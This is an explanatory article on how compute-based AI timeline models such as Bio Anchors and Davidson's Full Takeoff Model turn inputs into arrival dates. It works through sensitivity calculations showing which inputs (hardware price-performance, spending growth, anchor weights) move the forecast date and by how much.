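# Inputs that barely change the arrival dates of compute-based AI timeline models

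## How a compute-based model turns inputs into a date

Compute-based timeline models forecast when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing every cognitive task that people now do for pay. A forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system and how fast the computation available for training is growing. The model's arrival date is the year in which the available computation reaches the amount required. The larger models have dozens of inputs, and researchers argue fiercely about many of them. Several of the most disputed inputs each shift the arrival date by only a year or two when moved from the low end of their plausible range to the high end, while a few other inputs shift it by five or ten years.

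The approach goes back to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 compared the processing power of computers with that of the brain and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same comparison and settled on 2029. More elaborate models followed, and the newest, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), recounts this history.

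### Effective compute

These models measure computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. Training runs use so many that forecasters work in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, is 2 OOMs.

Raw FLOP is a poor measure over long periods, because better algorithms get the same result from less computation. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, therefore counts effective compute: physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. In his example, one FLOP with the software of 2025 might be worth ten with the software of 2020. A developer can get more effective compute in three ways: by spending more, by buying hardware with better price-performance (more FLOP per dollar), or by using better algorithms. The three multiply:

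effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Writing g for growth in OOMs per year,

g = g(spending) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(algorithms)

One doubling is 0.30 orders of magnitude (OOMs), so something that doubles every three years grows by 0.1 OOMs a year. Davidson guessed that world spending on computation would grow at this rate once investors recognize how much AI could earn. For software, he guessed a doubling about every 2.2 years, or 0.14 OOMs a year. He estimated the total at about 0.7 OOMs a year while developers can still devote a growing share of the world's chips to one training run, and about 0.4 after that share stops growing.

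The multiplication assumes that a better algorithm reduces the computation needed by the same factor in a small training run as in a huge one. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's report objected that some of these factors grow with scale. The evidence was a 2021 comparison of two neural network designs, the older LSTM and the transformer that now underlies language models, in which the transformer's advantage rose as the 0.18 power of the computation used. If that trend held from runs of 10²⁴ FLOP to runs of 10³⁶, the advantage would grow by a factor of about 150, or 2.2 OOMs. At half an OOM a year, this would be worth more than four years. The comparison covers only one pair of designs and the extrapolation spans twelve OOMs, so the figure is better treated as a reason for caution about the equation than as a correction to it.

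### The basic equation and its two slopes

Let G be the gap, in OOMs, between the largest training run so far and the training requirement, meaning the effective compute needed to train AI that reaches the milestone. If effective compute grows at a steady g OOMs per year, then

years to arrival = G / g

With a gap of 8 OOMs and growth of 1 OOM a year, arrival is 8 years away.

Differentiating gives two slopes. The first is 1/g, the delay in years from one extra OOM of requirement, which is one year in the example. Two estimates of the requirement that differ by a factor of three, or about half an OOM, therefore give dates only about six months apart.

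The second slope, for the growth rate, is −G/g², so a small increase in g brings arrival forward by roughly G/g² years per unit. In the example that is 8 years per unit, so raising g from 1.0 to 1.1 should bring arrival forward by about 0.8 years. (The exact figure is 0.73, since 8 divided by 1.1 is 7.27.) If one of the three components, such as hardware, supplies 0.1 of the 1.0, doubling its growth would bring arrival forward by about nine months, and stopping its growth would delay arrival by less than eleven months. Halving the total rate would double the wait to 16 years. A component can therefore be quite uncertain without changing the arrival date much, as long as it makes up a small part of the total rate.

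The arrival date is less sensitive to both the compute requirement and the growth rate when growth is faster. An extra OOM of requirement delays the date by two years at 0.5 OOMs a year, but by only one year at 1.0. For a given gap, a small error in the growth rate shifts the date four times as much at 0.5 as at 1.0.

### Three models

Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors (2020) estimates the compute needed to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. It draws several estimates from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and spreads probability over them. It then projects spending, hardware and algorithms along fixed paths. Its median date for transformative AI was 2050.

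Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) keeps Cotra's distribution for the requirement but lets AI speed up its own development. At each time step, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, converts it into a share of cognitive tasks that AI can automate, and uses that share to raise the pace of software research, hardware research and economic growth. The conversion depends on the effective FLOP gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to automate 100% of cognitive tasks than to automate 20%. Davidson's best guess is 4 OOMs, with anything from 1 to 8 plausible. His median date for AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks was 2043, compared with 2053 for Bio Anchors with the same requirements. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 2045 for his model, and the AI Futures Project quotes 2040.

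The AI Futures Model (December 2025) uses the time horizon of AI systems instead of the brain comparison. This is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the systems can complete. The model extrapolates it to find the effective compute at which AI could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project, then models how AI takes over the rest of AI research. With inputs from Eli Lifland, one of its creators, the median date for full coding automation was late 2030. Lifland then moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and for training data shortages that it leaves out.

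These dates are no longer current forecasts, and they refer to three different milestones. Computation and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson assumed. By late 2025, the AI Futures Project put the median of his model with updated inputs in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The original Full Takeoff Model is a good check on the basic equation because its growth rates are far from steady. Davidson's central requirement was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and the largest training run when he wrote had used about 3 × 10²⁴, so the gap was roughly 11.5 OOMs. His best-guess run closed it by 2044, about 21 years later. That is an average of 0.55 OOMs a year, so each extra OOM of requirement adds about 1.8 years. He also ran the model with the median requirement lowered by 5 OOMs, to about 10³¹. The median date moved from 2043.3 to 2033.7, or 1.9 years per OOM. Simple division therefore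 comes close to the simulation's result, despite the simulation's feedback loops, at least near the middle of the distribution. It is less accurate in the tail, where the date by which 80% of runs had reached the milestone moved from 2070 to 2044, or more than five years per OOM.

### Measuring an input's effect

An input's swing is the difference in arrival date between the low and high ends of its plausible range. It is roughly the change in date per unit of the input multiplied by the width of that range, so a swing can be small because the date is insensitive to the input or because the range is narrow.

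An input can also barely change the date because it takes effect too late. Davidson's model includes a physical ceiling on FLOP per dollar, and the returns to chip research shrink as hardware approaches it. He notes in the full text of his *Takeoff speeds report* that the ceiling makes no significant difference to the results if it is at least 10²⁵ FLOP per dollar. By his figures, a chip rented at a dollar an hour already delivered around 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. That leaves more than seven orders of magnitude for improvement, and presumably most runs of the model reach full automation before the returns have shrunk much.

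Modellers measure swings in two common ways. The first is to change one input while holding the others fixed. The code for the *Full Takeoff Model*, which the research organisation Epoch AI programmed for Davidson, sets each input to a conservative value and then an aggressive one, keeping the others at their best guesses. The second is to change one input while drawing the others from their plausible ranges in a Monte Carlo analysis, which runs the model thousands of times on random draws. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used this method in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It plotted the median arrival year from a pared-down model against each of the model's eight inputs in turn.

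The two tests can disagree. In the basic equation, if the gap ranges from 6 to 10 OOMs and growth is fixed at 1 OOM a year, the arrival date swings by 4 years. If growth is instead equally likely to be 0.5, 1 or 2 OOMs a year, the swing is 8, 4 or 2 years, with a mean of 4.7 and a median of 4. The median matches the first test's result only because the fixed growth rate was the middle of the three values. If the default had been 2 OOMs a year, the first test would have given a swing of 2 years, making the gap look half as important as it is in the typical case.

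The reviewer of Davidson's report worried that a sensitivity analysis run only at the default settings is misleading if an input matters more on one side of the defaults than on the other. The reviewer asked for each input's average effect across the other inputs' values, and for the effects of inputs taken in pairs. Trent Kannegieter's rework of one part of Davidson's model provides an example. It tested the parallelisation penalty, which is the loss in research progress per person when more people work at once. Changing the penalty from 0.7 to a much harsher 0.1 delayed the arrival date by about five years at best-guess settings. The delay was longer under conservative settings and shorter under aggressive ones, because full automation came as early as 2027 under the aggressive settings before the change.

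Inputs are often correlated, which complicates random sampling. Davidson gave his Monte Carlo a medium correlation between the training requirement and the effective FLOP gap, because if full automation needs some very compute-intensive kind of training, the first 20% of tasks will probably be automated much earlier. Anyone who changes the requirement must then decide whether to change the gap too. If they do, the result describes what one would expect on learning that the requirement is high, rather than the effect of the requirement alone. Formal sensitivity measures are designed to separate such effects, but most published results for these models come from the two simpler tests.

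### What does move the date

In the first two models the training requirement does most of the work. Davidson published arrival dates for three values of it:

| Training requirement (FLOP with 2020 algorithms) | Effective FLOP gap | Bio Anchors | Full Takeoff Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 3 OOMs | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 4 OOMs | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 6 OOMs | 2062 | 2050 |

The dates span 19 years in Bio Anchors and 12 in the Full Takeoff Model. Each OOM adds only two or three years on average, but the requirement dominates because it is uncertain by a factor of a million, and few other quantities in these models are. The first slope also changes within the Bio Anchors column, where the lower three OOMs add 7 years and the upper three add 12. This is because Cotra assumes that spending on the largest run slows to 3% growth a year after it reaches about $200 billion, and a smaller g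 means a longer delay for every further OOM. The Full Takeoff Model's 12 years doesn't isolate the effect of the requirement, since the effective FLOP gap also widens down the table, and a wider gap makes arrival earlier.

Some other choices in Davidson's model each move the arrival date by several years. He assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, which was deliberately cautious, since most measurements in particular fields gave one to two years. He estimated that a more aggressive assumption would bring arrival forward by two to five years. Allowing developers to make up for a smaller training run by giving the finished AI more time to think brought it forward by about five years. Letting AI contribute to research at all also brought it forward, and accounts for about six years of the difference from Bio Anchors.

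In the AI Futures Model, the shape of the time-horizon trend matters about as much. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of its creators, prefers a curve on which each doubling comes more easily than the last. Replacing it with a plain exponential, while keeping his other inputs the same, delayed full coding automation by five years, to 2034. The date also depends on how fast the exponential grows, and with the doubling time of about four months seen in the most recent data, Kokotajlo got 2030. METR's smaller model doesn't use a time horizon. The inputs with the largest effects on its median year are how steeply the returns to software research diminish and how quickly automation spreads through AI research as effective compute grows. Its other inputs have modest effects.

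Davidson also published a ranking of inputs, which readers could easily mistake for a ranking by effect on the arrival date. In order of importance, his list runs:

1. the training requirement;
2. the effective FLOP gap;
3. the parallelisation penalty;
4. the returns to software research;
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy;
6. how tightly the tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back research;
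7. how far extra thinking time can stand in for a larger training run.

The ranking is based on how much each input affects takeoff speed. Takeoff is the period between AI that automates a good part of cognitive work and AI that automates all of it, and Davidson measures it from 20% of tasks to 100%. Epoch AI's code likewise sorts the inputs by how much they change the length of takeoff. Epoch's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls the exercise "a superficial sensitivity analysis".

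An input can matter a great deal for takeoff and much less for arrival. In Davidson's best-guess run, takeoff lasts about five of the roughly 21 years. His *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that AI's own contribution to software and hardware progress becomes significant when roughly 25% of tasks are automated. An input that works mainly through that contribution, like the fifth and sixth on the list, therefore affects only the last part of the run. Halving the length of takeoff may move the arrival date by two or three years.

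The second input on the list, the effective FLOP gap, pushes the two outputs in opposite directions. With the training requirement fixed at 10³⁶ FLOP, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks at 10³² FLOP if the gap is 4 OOMs, but only at 10³⁴ FLOP if the gap is 2 OOMs. The narrower gap shortens takeoff because there is less distance to cover, but it also means that AI starts giving serious help with research two OOMs later, which delays full automation. The reviewer found this counterintuitive enough to recommend a reminder wherever the website compares "aggressive" and "conservative" settings, since a setting that is aggressive about takeoff can be conservative about the date.

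## How fast computing gets cheaper

Lengthening the doubling time of FLOP per dollar from 2 years to 3.5 delays the arrival date by only about six months, so long as spending keeps growing and algorithms keep improving roughly as they have. If both slow down, the same change can delay it by eight years. How fast hardware price-performance will grow is one of the oldest disputes in AI forecasting. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, held for decades, but transistors can't shrink forever, and sceptics expect progress to slow or stop.

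### Measured trends

Cotra extrapolated past prices directly. In Bio Anchors, FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years until it approaches a maximum. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found a doubling time of 2.46 years for graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip developers mostly use to train AI, and 2.07 years for GPUs used in machine learning.

Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, the newest measurement, shows faster improvement. It covers 24 AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025. For each quarter, it divides the total computing power of the chips sold by their total cost in constant 2025 dollars. The result rose by about 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

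The estimate rests on only twelve quarters of data, and most of the growth came in one burst. From 2023 to mid-2024, price-performance rose at only 6% a year. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved from Nvidia's H100 to the company's next generation of chips, Blackwell. The confidence interval comes from resampling the same twelve quarters, so it can't show whether a period with one big product change is typical. A longer comparison lends the estimate some support. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but is roughly 200 times as powerful, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. That is 5.2 doublings in about nine years, or again one every 1.7 years.

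The estimate also depends on how performance is defined. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving its precision scores no better. Developers who can train at lower precision may therefore gain more than 49% a year. However, real workloads rarely reach the theoretical peak. Epoch AI also counts Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what they cost to procure, which makes their performance per dollar look better. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the average chip sold in late 2025, a difference equal to more than two years of hardware progress.

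### Research spending as the driver

Davidson doesn't extrapolate the price trend. In his *Takeoff speeds report*, he uses a semi-endogenous growth model, a standard tool in the economics of innovation. It relates progress to cumulative research, meaning all the research spending up to a given date:

growth of FLOP per dollar = r × growth of cumulative research

Here r is the number of times FLOP per dollar doubles when cumulative research doubles once. Davidson estimated it for several periods by dividing one growth rate by the other:

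| Period | Growth of cumulative research (per year) | Doubling time of FLOP per dollar | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 7.9% | 1.3 years | 6.7 |
| 1970–2008 | 8.5% | 1.1 years | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 5.4% | 3.0 years | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022 (GPUs only) | 5.4% | 2.5 years | 5.2 |

He took the GPU figure of 5.2 as his best guess. According to the table, progress slowed after 2008 because cumulative research grew more slowly and each doubling of it improved hardware less. The model predicts only the first effect. If cumulative research grows at 5% a year, going back to r = 7.1 would give a doubling time of 2.0 years, while r = 4.3 would give 3.2 years. Much of the disagreement about future hardware is therefore about whether long-run or recent returns are the better guide.

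Davidson expects spending on hardware research to grow about 17% a year, up from around 5%, once investors recognise how much AI could earn. With r at 5.2, steady growth of 17% in cumulative research would double FLOP per dollar every nine months. That looks like it should bring the arrival date forward by many years.

Bigger research budgets don't quickly make computing cheaper, because a few years of higher spending add relatively little to decades of accumulated research. According to the summary of the report that Open Philanthropy published, cumulative research takes about eight years to reach even 10% growth, and the parallelisation penalty lengthens the lag. Manufacturers must then produce the better chips, which at first make up only a small part of the world's stock.

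The Monte Carlo results reflect these delays. The median doubling time of FLOP per dollar is 3.1 years ten years before full automation and still 2.7 years five years before. It falls to 1.2 years two years before full automation and to 0.3 years in the final year, by which time AI does much of the research and little of the gap is left to close.

Davidson thought this forecast might be too slow. It assumes no sudden jump in research budgets, although a company planning a trillion-dollar training run would have good reason to pay for one. It also starts from the research budget of the whole semiconductor industry, about $80 billion in 2022, rather than the budget for AI chips alone, which was perhaps a few billion dollars and had far more room to grow. Over longer periods the forecast could instead be too fast, because replacing today's chips with an entirely new kind would draw on materials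 science and other fields whose budgets are already large and have less room to grow quickly.

### Physical limits

A common objection is that the current type of chip is close to its limits, so the historical relation between research and progress will no longer hold. Davidson did not investigate the engineering, but he answered in the *Takeoff speeds report* that his model already makes each doubling harder than the last, and that a new type of chip could improve faster than the present one. His ceiling on FLOP per dollar makes progress harder still, because r falls by an equal amount with each order of magnitude of improvement and reaches zero at the ceiling. If hardware is 6 orders of magnitude below the ceiling and r is 2, r will have dropped to 1 after 3 orders of magnitude of progress.

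Davidson found that a ceiling on FLOP per dollar hardly matters if it is at least 10²⁵, which left 7.4 OOMs of room for growth. A rough calculation shows why. If FLOP per dollar starts out growing at 0.12 OOMs a year, over 20 years it would gain 2.4 OOMs with no ceiling and about 2.05 with one at 10²⁵. Effective compute grows by an average of 0.55 OOMs a year in his best-guess run, so losing 0.35 OOMs would delay arrival by about eight months.

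A much lower ceiling of 10²⁰ would reduce progress over the same period by about 0.9 OOMs, a delay of about 19 months. This simple calculation leaves out AI's help with chip research, much of which a low ceiling would waste, so the delay in the full model would presumably be longer.

Hardware price-performance has improved since Davidson wrote, which leaves less room for further gains. At the average price-performance that Epoch AI measured for late 2025, a chip doing 16-bit arithmetic at its theoretical peak for two years would deliver around 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar of purchase price. A ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP per dollar would still be more than 6 orders of magnitude higher.

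### Hardware's share of growth

The arrival date barely moves mainly because cheaper hardware supplies only a small part of the growth in effective compute. In his slides for a talk, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson attributed about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year of the preceding decade's growth to higher spending, 0.1 to cheaper computing and 0.4 to better algorithms. He expected spending to contribute less during the takeoff period because budgets and chip supply would hit limits. He expected the other two contributions to roughly double with AI's help.

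The current split between higher spending and cheaper computing is similar. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. The cost of training grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. The product of these two factors is 5.2, close to the estimated growth in compute, although the figures cover different periods.

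Algorithmic progress is harder to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a review revised in February 2026, quotes three similar estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimated about 3 times a year by taking the fall in the price of running AI at a fixed benchmark score and dividing out the decline in hardware prices. That figure therefore describes the efficiency of running models more than the efficiency of training them.

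With algorithms at 3 times a year, the latest split can be set beside the earlier ones. All the growth rates are in OOMs a year:

| | Spending | Cheaper computing | Algorithms | Total | Share from cheaper computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors, early years | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 33% |
| Bio Anchors, after spending slows | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 47% |
| Davidson, preceding decade | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 10% |
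| Davidson, forecast for takeoff | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 15% |
| Late 2026 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 1.19 | 14% |

The dispute over hardware mattered much more in Bio Anchors than it would in a model with current growth rates. Cotra expected cheaper computing to supply a third of all growth in effective compute at first and nearly half later. Her hardware assumption has held up reasonably well, but spending and algorithmic efficiency have both grown about four times as fast as she assumed.

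Other estimates of algorithmic progress change hardware's share of total growth but don't make it large. The lowest, from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, is about 1.6 times a year with data and model size held fixed. Lifland's best guess in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* is 6.3 times. The highest, 60 times, is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI risk research organisation. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that reach each level of capability with the least training compute. Cheaper computing would supply 19% of total growth with Gundlach's estimate, 11% with Lifland's and 7% with MIRI's.

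These estimates measure different things, but anyone unsure which one belongs in the model faces far more uncertainty from that choice than from hardware. If spending and hardware kept growing at their current rates, a gap of 8 orders of magnitude would take 8.7 years to close if algorithms became 1.6 times as efficient each year, and 3.2 years if they became 60 times as efficient each year.

### Fast and slow growth

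Suppose that the gap is 8 OOMs and that spending and algorithms together contribute 0.9 OOMs a year. If FLOP per dollar doubles every 2 years, it adds 0.15 OOMs a year, and if it doubles every 3.5 years, it adds 0.09. The waits are

8 / (0.9 + 0.15) = 7.6 years

8 / (0.9 + 0.09) = 8.1 years

The arrival date varies by half a year, or slightly less with the split for late 2026 and Epoch AI's range of 1.4 to 2.3 years for the doubling time.

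Even a complete end to hardware progress would have a fairly small effect under these conditions. At the late-2026 rates, the gap closes in 6.7 years. If FLOP per dollar stopped rising today and nothing else changed, it would close in 7.8 years.

The three sources of growth may not be independent. Researchers use computing power to test new algorithms, so if chips stopped getting cheaper, algorithms would probably improve more slowly too. The growth rate of training compute would fall by about a quarter. As a rough upper bound, suppose algorithmic progress slowed by the same proportion. The gap would then close in 8.8 years, a delay of about two years instead of one.

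The picture changes when the other sources dry up. Cotra's eventual 3% annual growth in spending adds only 0.013 OOMs a year, and her doubling time of roughly 2.5 years for algorithmic efficiency adds 0.12. The two doubling times for hardware now give

8 / (0.013 + 0.12 + 0.15) = 28 years

8 / (0.013 + 0.12 + 0.09) = 36 years

The hardware forecasts still differ by about 0.06 OOMs a year, but that difference now moves the date about 17 times as far because total growth is much slower. If hardware progress stopped under these conditions, the wait would be 60 years.

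The swing becomes this large only if spending and algorithms both slow down. If spending growth falls to 3% a year but algorithms still improve by a factor of 3 each year, the waits are 12.5 and 13.9 years. If algorithms slow down but spending on training still grows by a factor of 3.5 each year, the waits are 9.8 and 10.7 years.

Real timelines may begin in the fast regime and end in the slow one. The following table uses the 8-OOM gap and the rates of the worked example, with both slowdowns arriving at the same time:

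| Length of fast period | Wait if FLOP per dollar doubles every 2 years | Wait if it doubles every 3.5 years | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the gap closes | 7.6 years | 8.1 years | 0.5 years |
| 7 years | 9.3 years | 12.0 years | 2.7 years |
| 5 years | 14.7 years | 19.0 years | 4.3 years |
| 3 years | 20.1 years | 26.0 years | 5.9 years |
| None | 28.2 years | 36.5 years | 8.3 years |

If the fast period ends only a year before the gap would have closed, the swing in the arrival date is already more than five times as large. Growth is then so much slower that the last order of magnitude takes about as long as several did during the fast period, and hardware accounts for a major part of the remaining growth.

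### How long spending can keep growing

Spending on AI chips is still rising steeply, though less steeply than spending on the largest training runs. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to sales of about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in 2025 dollars. The total tripled in 2024 but grew by only about 60% in 2025. Better chips partly offset the slowdown. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. That is 0.40 OOMs a year, compared with 0.70 for the training compute of frontier models.

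The largest training runs can grow faster than the world's supply of chips only while leading developers take a rising share of it, and those developers' budgets have grown accordingly. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of that year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

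One training run's share of the world's computing can't rise indefinitely. Davidson suggested in the *Takeoff speeds report* that a run could realistically use at most about 10% of what the world's chips can do in a year, for instance by taking 30% of them for four months. Epoch AI's sales figures imply that buyers acquired the equivalent of about 22 million H100s from 2023 to 2025, and that the total would reach perhaps 48 million by the autumn of 2026 if sales stayed on trend. According to Epoch AI, the largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. A training run that filled it for four months would use roughly 1% of the computing that 48 million H100s can do in a year.

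By this estimate, developers have about one OOM of room left. Their share is growing by 0.3 OOMs a year (0.70 minus 0.40), so they would use up that room in about three years. The room would last longer if, as seems likely, today's largest runs occupy less than the whole data centre.

Budgets suggest a similar date. If Anthropic's annual spending rate of about $40 billion kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion in 2.3 years, around the end of 2028. That is about 1% of world output, Davidson's cap on spending for a single run. Spending on one run would reach the cap later, because Anthropic's total also includes the cost of running models for customers. Epoch AI expects current trends to continue through 2030, but there are already signs of strain. The next site Epoch mentions, Meta's Hyperion, should have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Unless a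 larger one opens first, the capacity of the biggest site will grow only a little more than twofold a year, well below the recent fivefold annual growth in training compute. To keep up that pace, developers would have to spread runs across several sites or train for longer.

Spending could still grow faster than 3% a year after the fast period ends. Davidson's guess that it would double about every three years reflects how quickly the industry can make more chips. He based it on the growth of chipmakers' revenues, the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory and the expansion of munitions production in the Second World War.

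Growth at the late-2026 rate since mid-2022 would have reduced the gap to Davidson's central requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP from about 11.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) to about 6.3, and three more fast years would leave slightly less than 3. Suppose that spending then grows at Davidson's slower rate and that AI contributes nothing to research. Whether computing per dollar doubles every 2 years or every 3.5 would change the arrival date by about eight months if algorithms kept improving threefold each year, and by a little over two years if they slowed to Cotra's rate. With her 3% growth in spending as well, the difference would be almost four years. If the true requirement is 3 OOMs lower, the gap closes at about the time the fast period ends, and the difference is only a few months.

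## How the biological anchors are weighted

Moving a tenth of the probability from one of Cotra's biological anchors, which are comparisons with brains and evolution, to a neighbouring one changes the arrival date in Bio Anchors by about a year and a half at most. The highest anchor is 13 orders of magnitude above the lowest, so choosing a single anchor would largely determine the date. But Cotra spread her probability over all of them, so disputes about the proportions affect the median much less.

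### Six estimates of the training requirement

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to about age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network somewhat larger than a brain, with seconds or minutes of experience per data point | 10³¹ | 20% |
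| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, with years of experience per data point | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As for short, with hours or days per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | As for short, with months or years per data point | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
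| None of these | More than the evolution anchor implies | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts with a brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Cotra raised this by 3 OOMs, partly because AI systems already needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each with about the computing power of a nematode worm (10⁴ FLOP per second). Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. She left that total unadjusted, although she thought researchers could probably do better than natural selection.

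The three neural network anchors use a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

F is the computation that the AI performs per second of experience, about 10¹⁶ FLOP. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network, which Cotra put at around 3 × 10¹⁴. K is a constant, and K × P^0.8 is the number of data points that a network of this size needs. H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether one version of the system is doing better than another. It is very short for a network that predicts the next word, but might be months for one that must learn a new profession.

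Training computation rises in direct proportion to the horizon length H, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty. She considered anything from one second to several years plausible. H is hard to pin down because it depends heavily on how the training data is divided between short and long skills. In one of her examples, a share q of the data goes to the shortest skills, the same share of what remains goes to skills ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. Lowering q from 0.8 to 0.2 lengthens the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, which raises the training requirement by about 5 orders of magnitude.

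The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but cuts the parameters to 750 million, the number of bytes in human DNA. Cotra was sceptical of it. A mouse's genome is about as large as a person's, so by the same logic a couple of million dollars should have been enough to train an AI that learns new video games as a person does, but nobody had done so.

### How the anchors combine

Each anchor is a probability distribution around its median. Cotra first ruled out values below 10²³ FLOP, roughly what DeepMind had used to train its StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of values between there and 10²⁷. She reasoned that if so little compute could produce transformative AI, some company would probably have done it already. These changes removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and they raised the lifetime median from 10²⁷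 to 10²⁸ FLOP.

She then set the weights, working partly from the top down. She put 90% on evolution's total compute or less being enough, and 80% on the long-horizon anchor's compute or less being enough. She judged the four anchors requiring the least compute individually, giving them a combined 65%. This left 15% for the long-horizon anchor (80% minus 65%) and 10% for evolution (90% minus 80%).

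The combined distribution is a weighted sum. If Fᵢ(x) is the share of anchor i's distribution below x, and wᵢ is its weight, the probability that the requirement is below x is

M(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + … + w₆F₆(x)

The median is the x at which M(x) reaches 0.5. The three anchors that require the least compute supply 35% of the probability, and the lower half of the medium-horizon anchor supplies another 15%. If the distributions didn't overlap, the combined median would equal the medium-horizon anchor's median, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. But they overlap a good deal, and the combined median is slightly higher.

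### How far a change of weights moves the median

Suppose that a forecaster moves a share δ of the total weight from anchor b to a cheaper anchor a. At the old median, the probability below rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + δ(Fₐ − F_b). The new median must lie far enough to the left to remove that excess. If f is the density at the old median, meaning the probability per OOM there, then

shift in median ≈ −δ(Fₐ − F_b) / f

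Suppose a tenth of the total weight moves from one anchor to another that puts 40 percentage points more probability below the current median compute requirement. If the combined distribution has about 8% of its probability per order of magnitude near the median, the median falls by half an order of magnitude. The shift is small because few people want to move more than a tenth or two of the weight, neighbouring anchors overlap, and plenty of probability lies close to the median.

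Published reweightings either change other inputs at the same time or give no figures, so the numbers below come from a simplified reconstruction, not from Cotra. It treats each anchor as a bell curve over orders of magnitude (OOMs) of FLOP, centered on Cotra's median with a standard deviation of 3 OOMs. The combined median is about 10³⁵ FLOP. This fits Davidson's central requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP, since he assumed that automating every cognitive task takes one OOM more than transformative AI. The combined distribution has a density of 0.076 per OOM at its median. The share of each anchor's distribution below the combined median is 99% for the lifetime anchor, 91% for short horizons, 70% for the genome, 57% for medium horizons, 16% for long horizons and 2% for evolution.

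Davidson's arrival dates for requirements between 10³³ and 10³⁹ FLOP work out at about three years per OOM in Bio Anchors and two in the Full Takeoff Model. At those rates, moving ten percentage points of weight has these effects:

| From | To | Fall in median requirement | Earlier arrival, Bio Anchors | Earlier arrival, Full Takeoff Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium horizon | Genome | 0.2 OOMs | 0.6 years | 0.4 years |
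| Medium horizon | Short horizon | 0.4 OOMs | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| Long horizon | Medium horizon | 0.5 OOMs | 1.5 years | 1.0 year |
| Long horizon | Short horizon | 1.0 OOM | 3.0 years | 2.0 years |
| Evolution | Short horizon | 1.2 OOMs | 3.6 years | 2.4 years |

Moving ten points of weight from the long to the medium horizons lowers the median by about half an order of magnitude (OOM), whether the assumed standard deviation is 2 or 4 OOMs.

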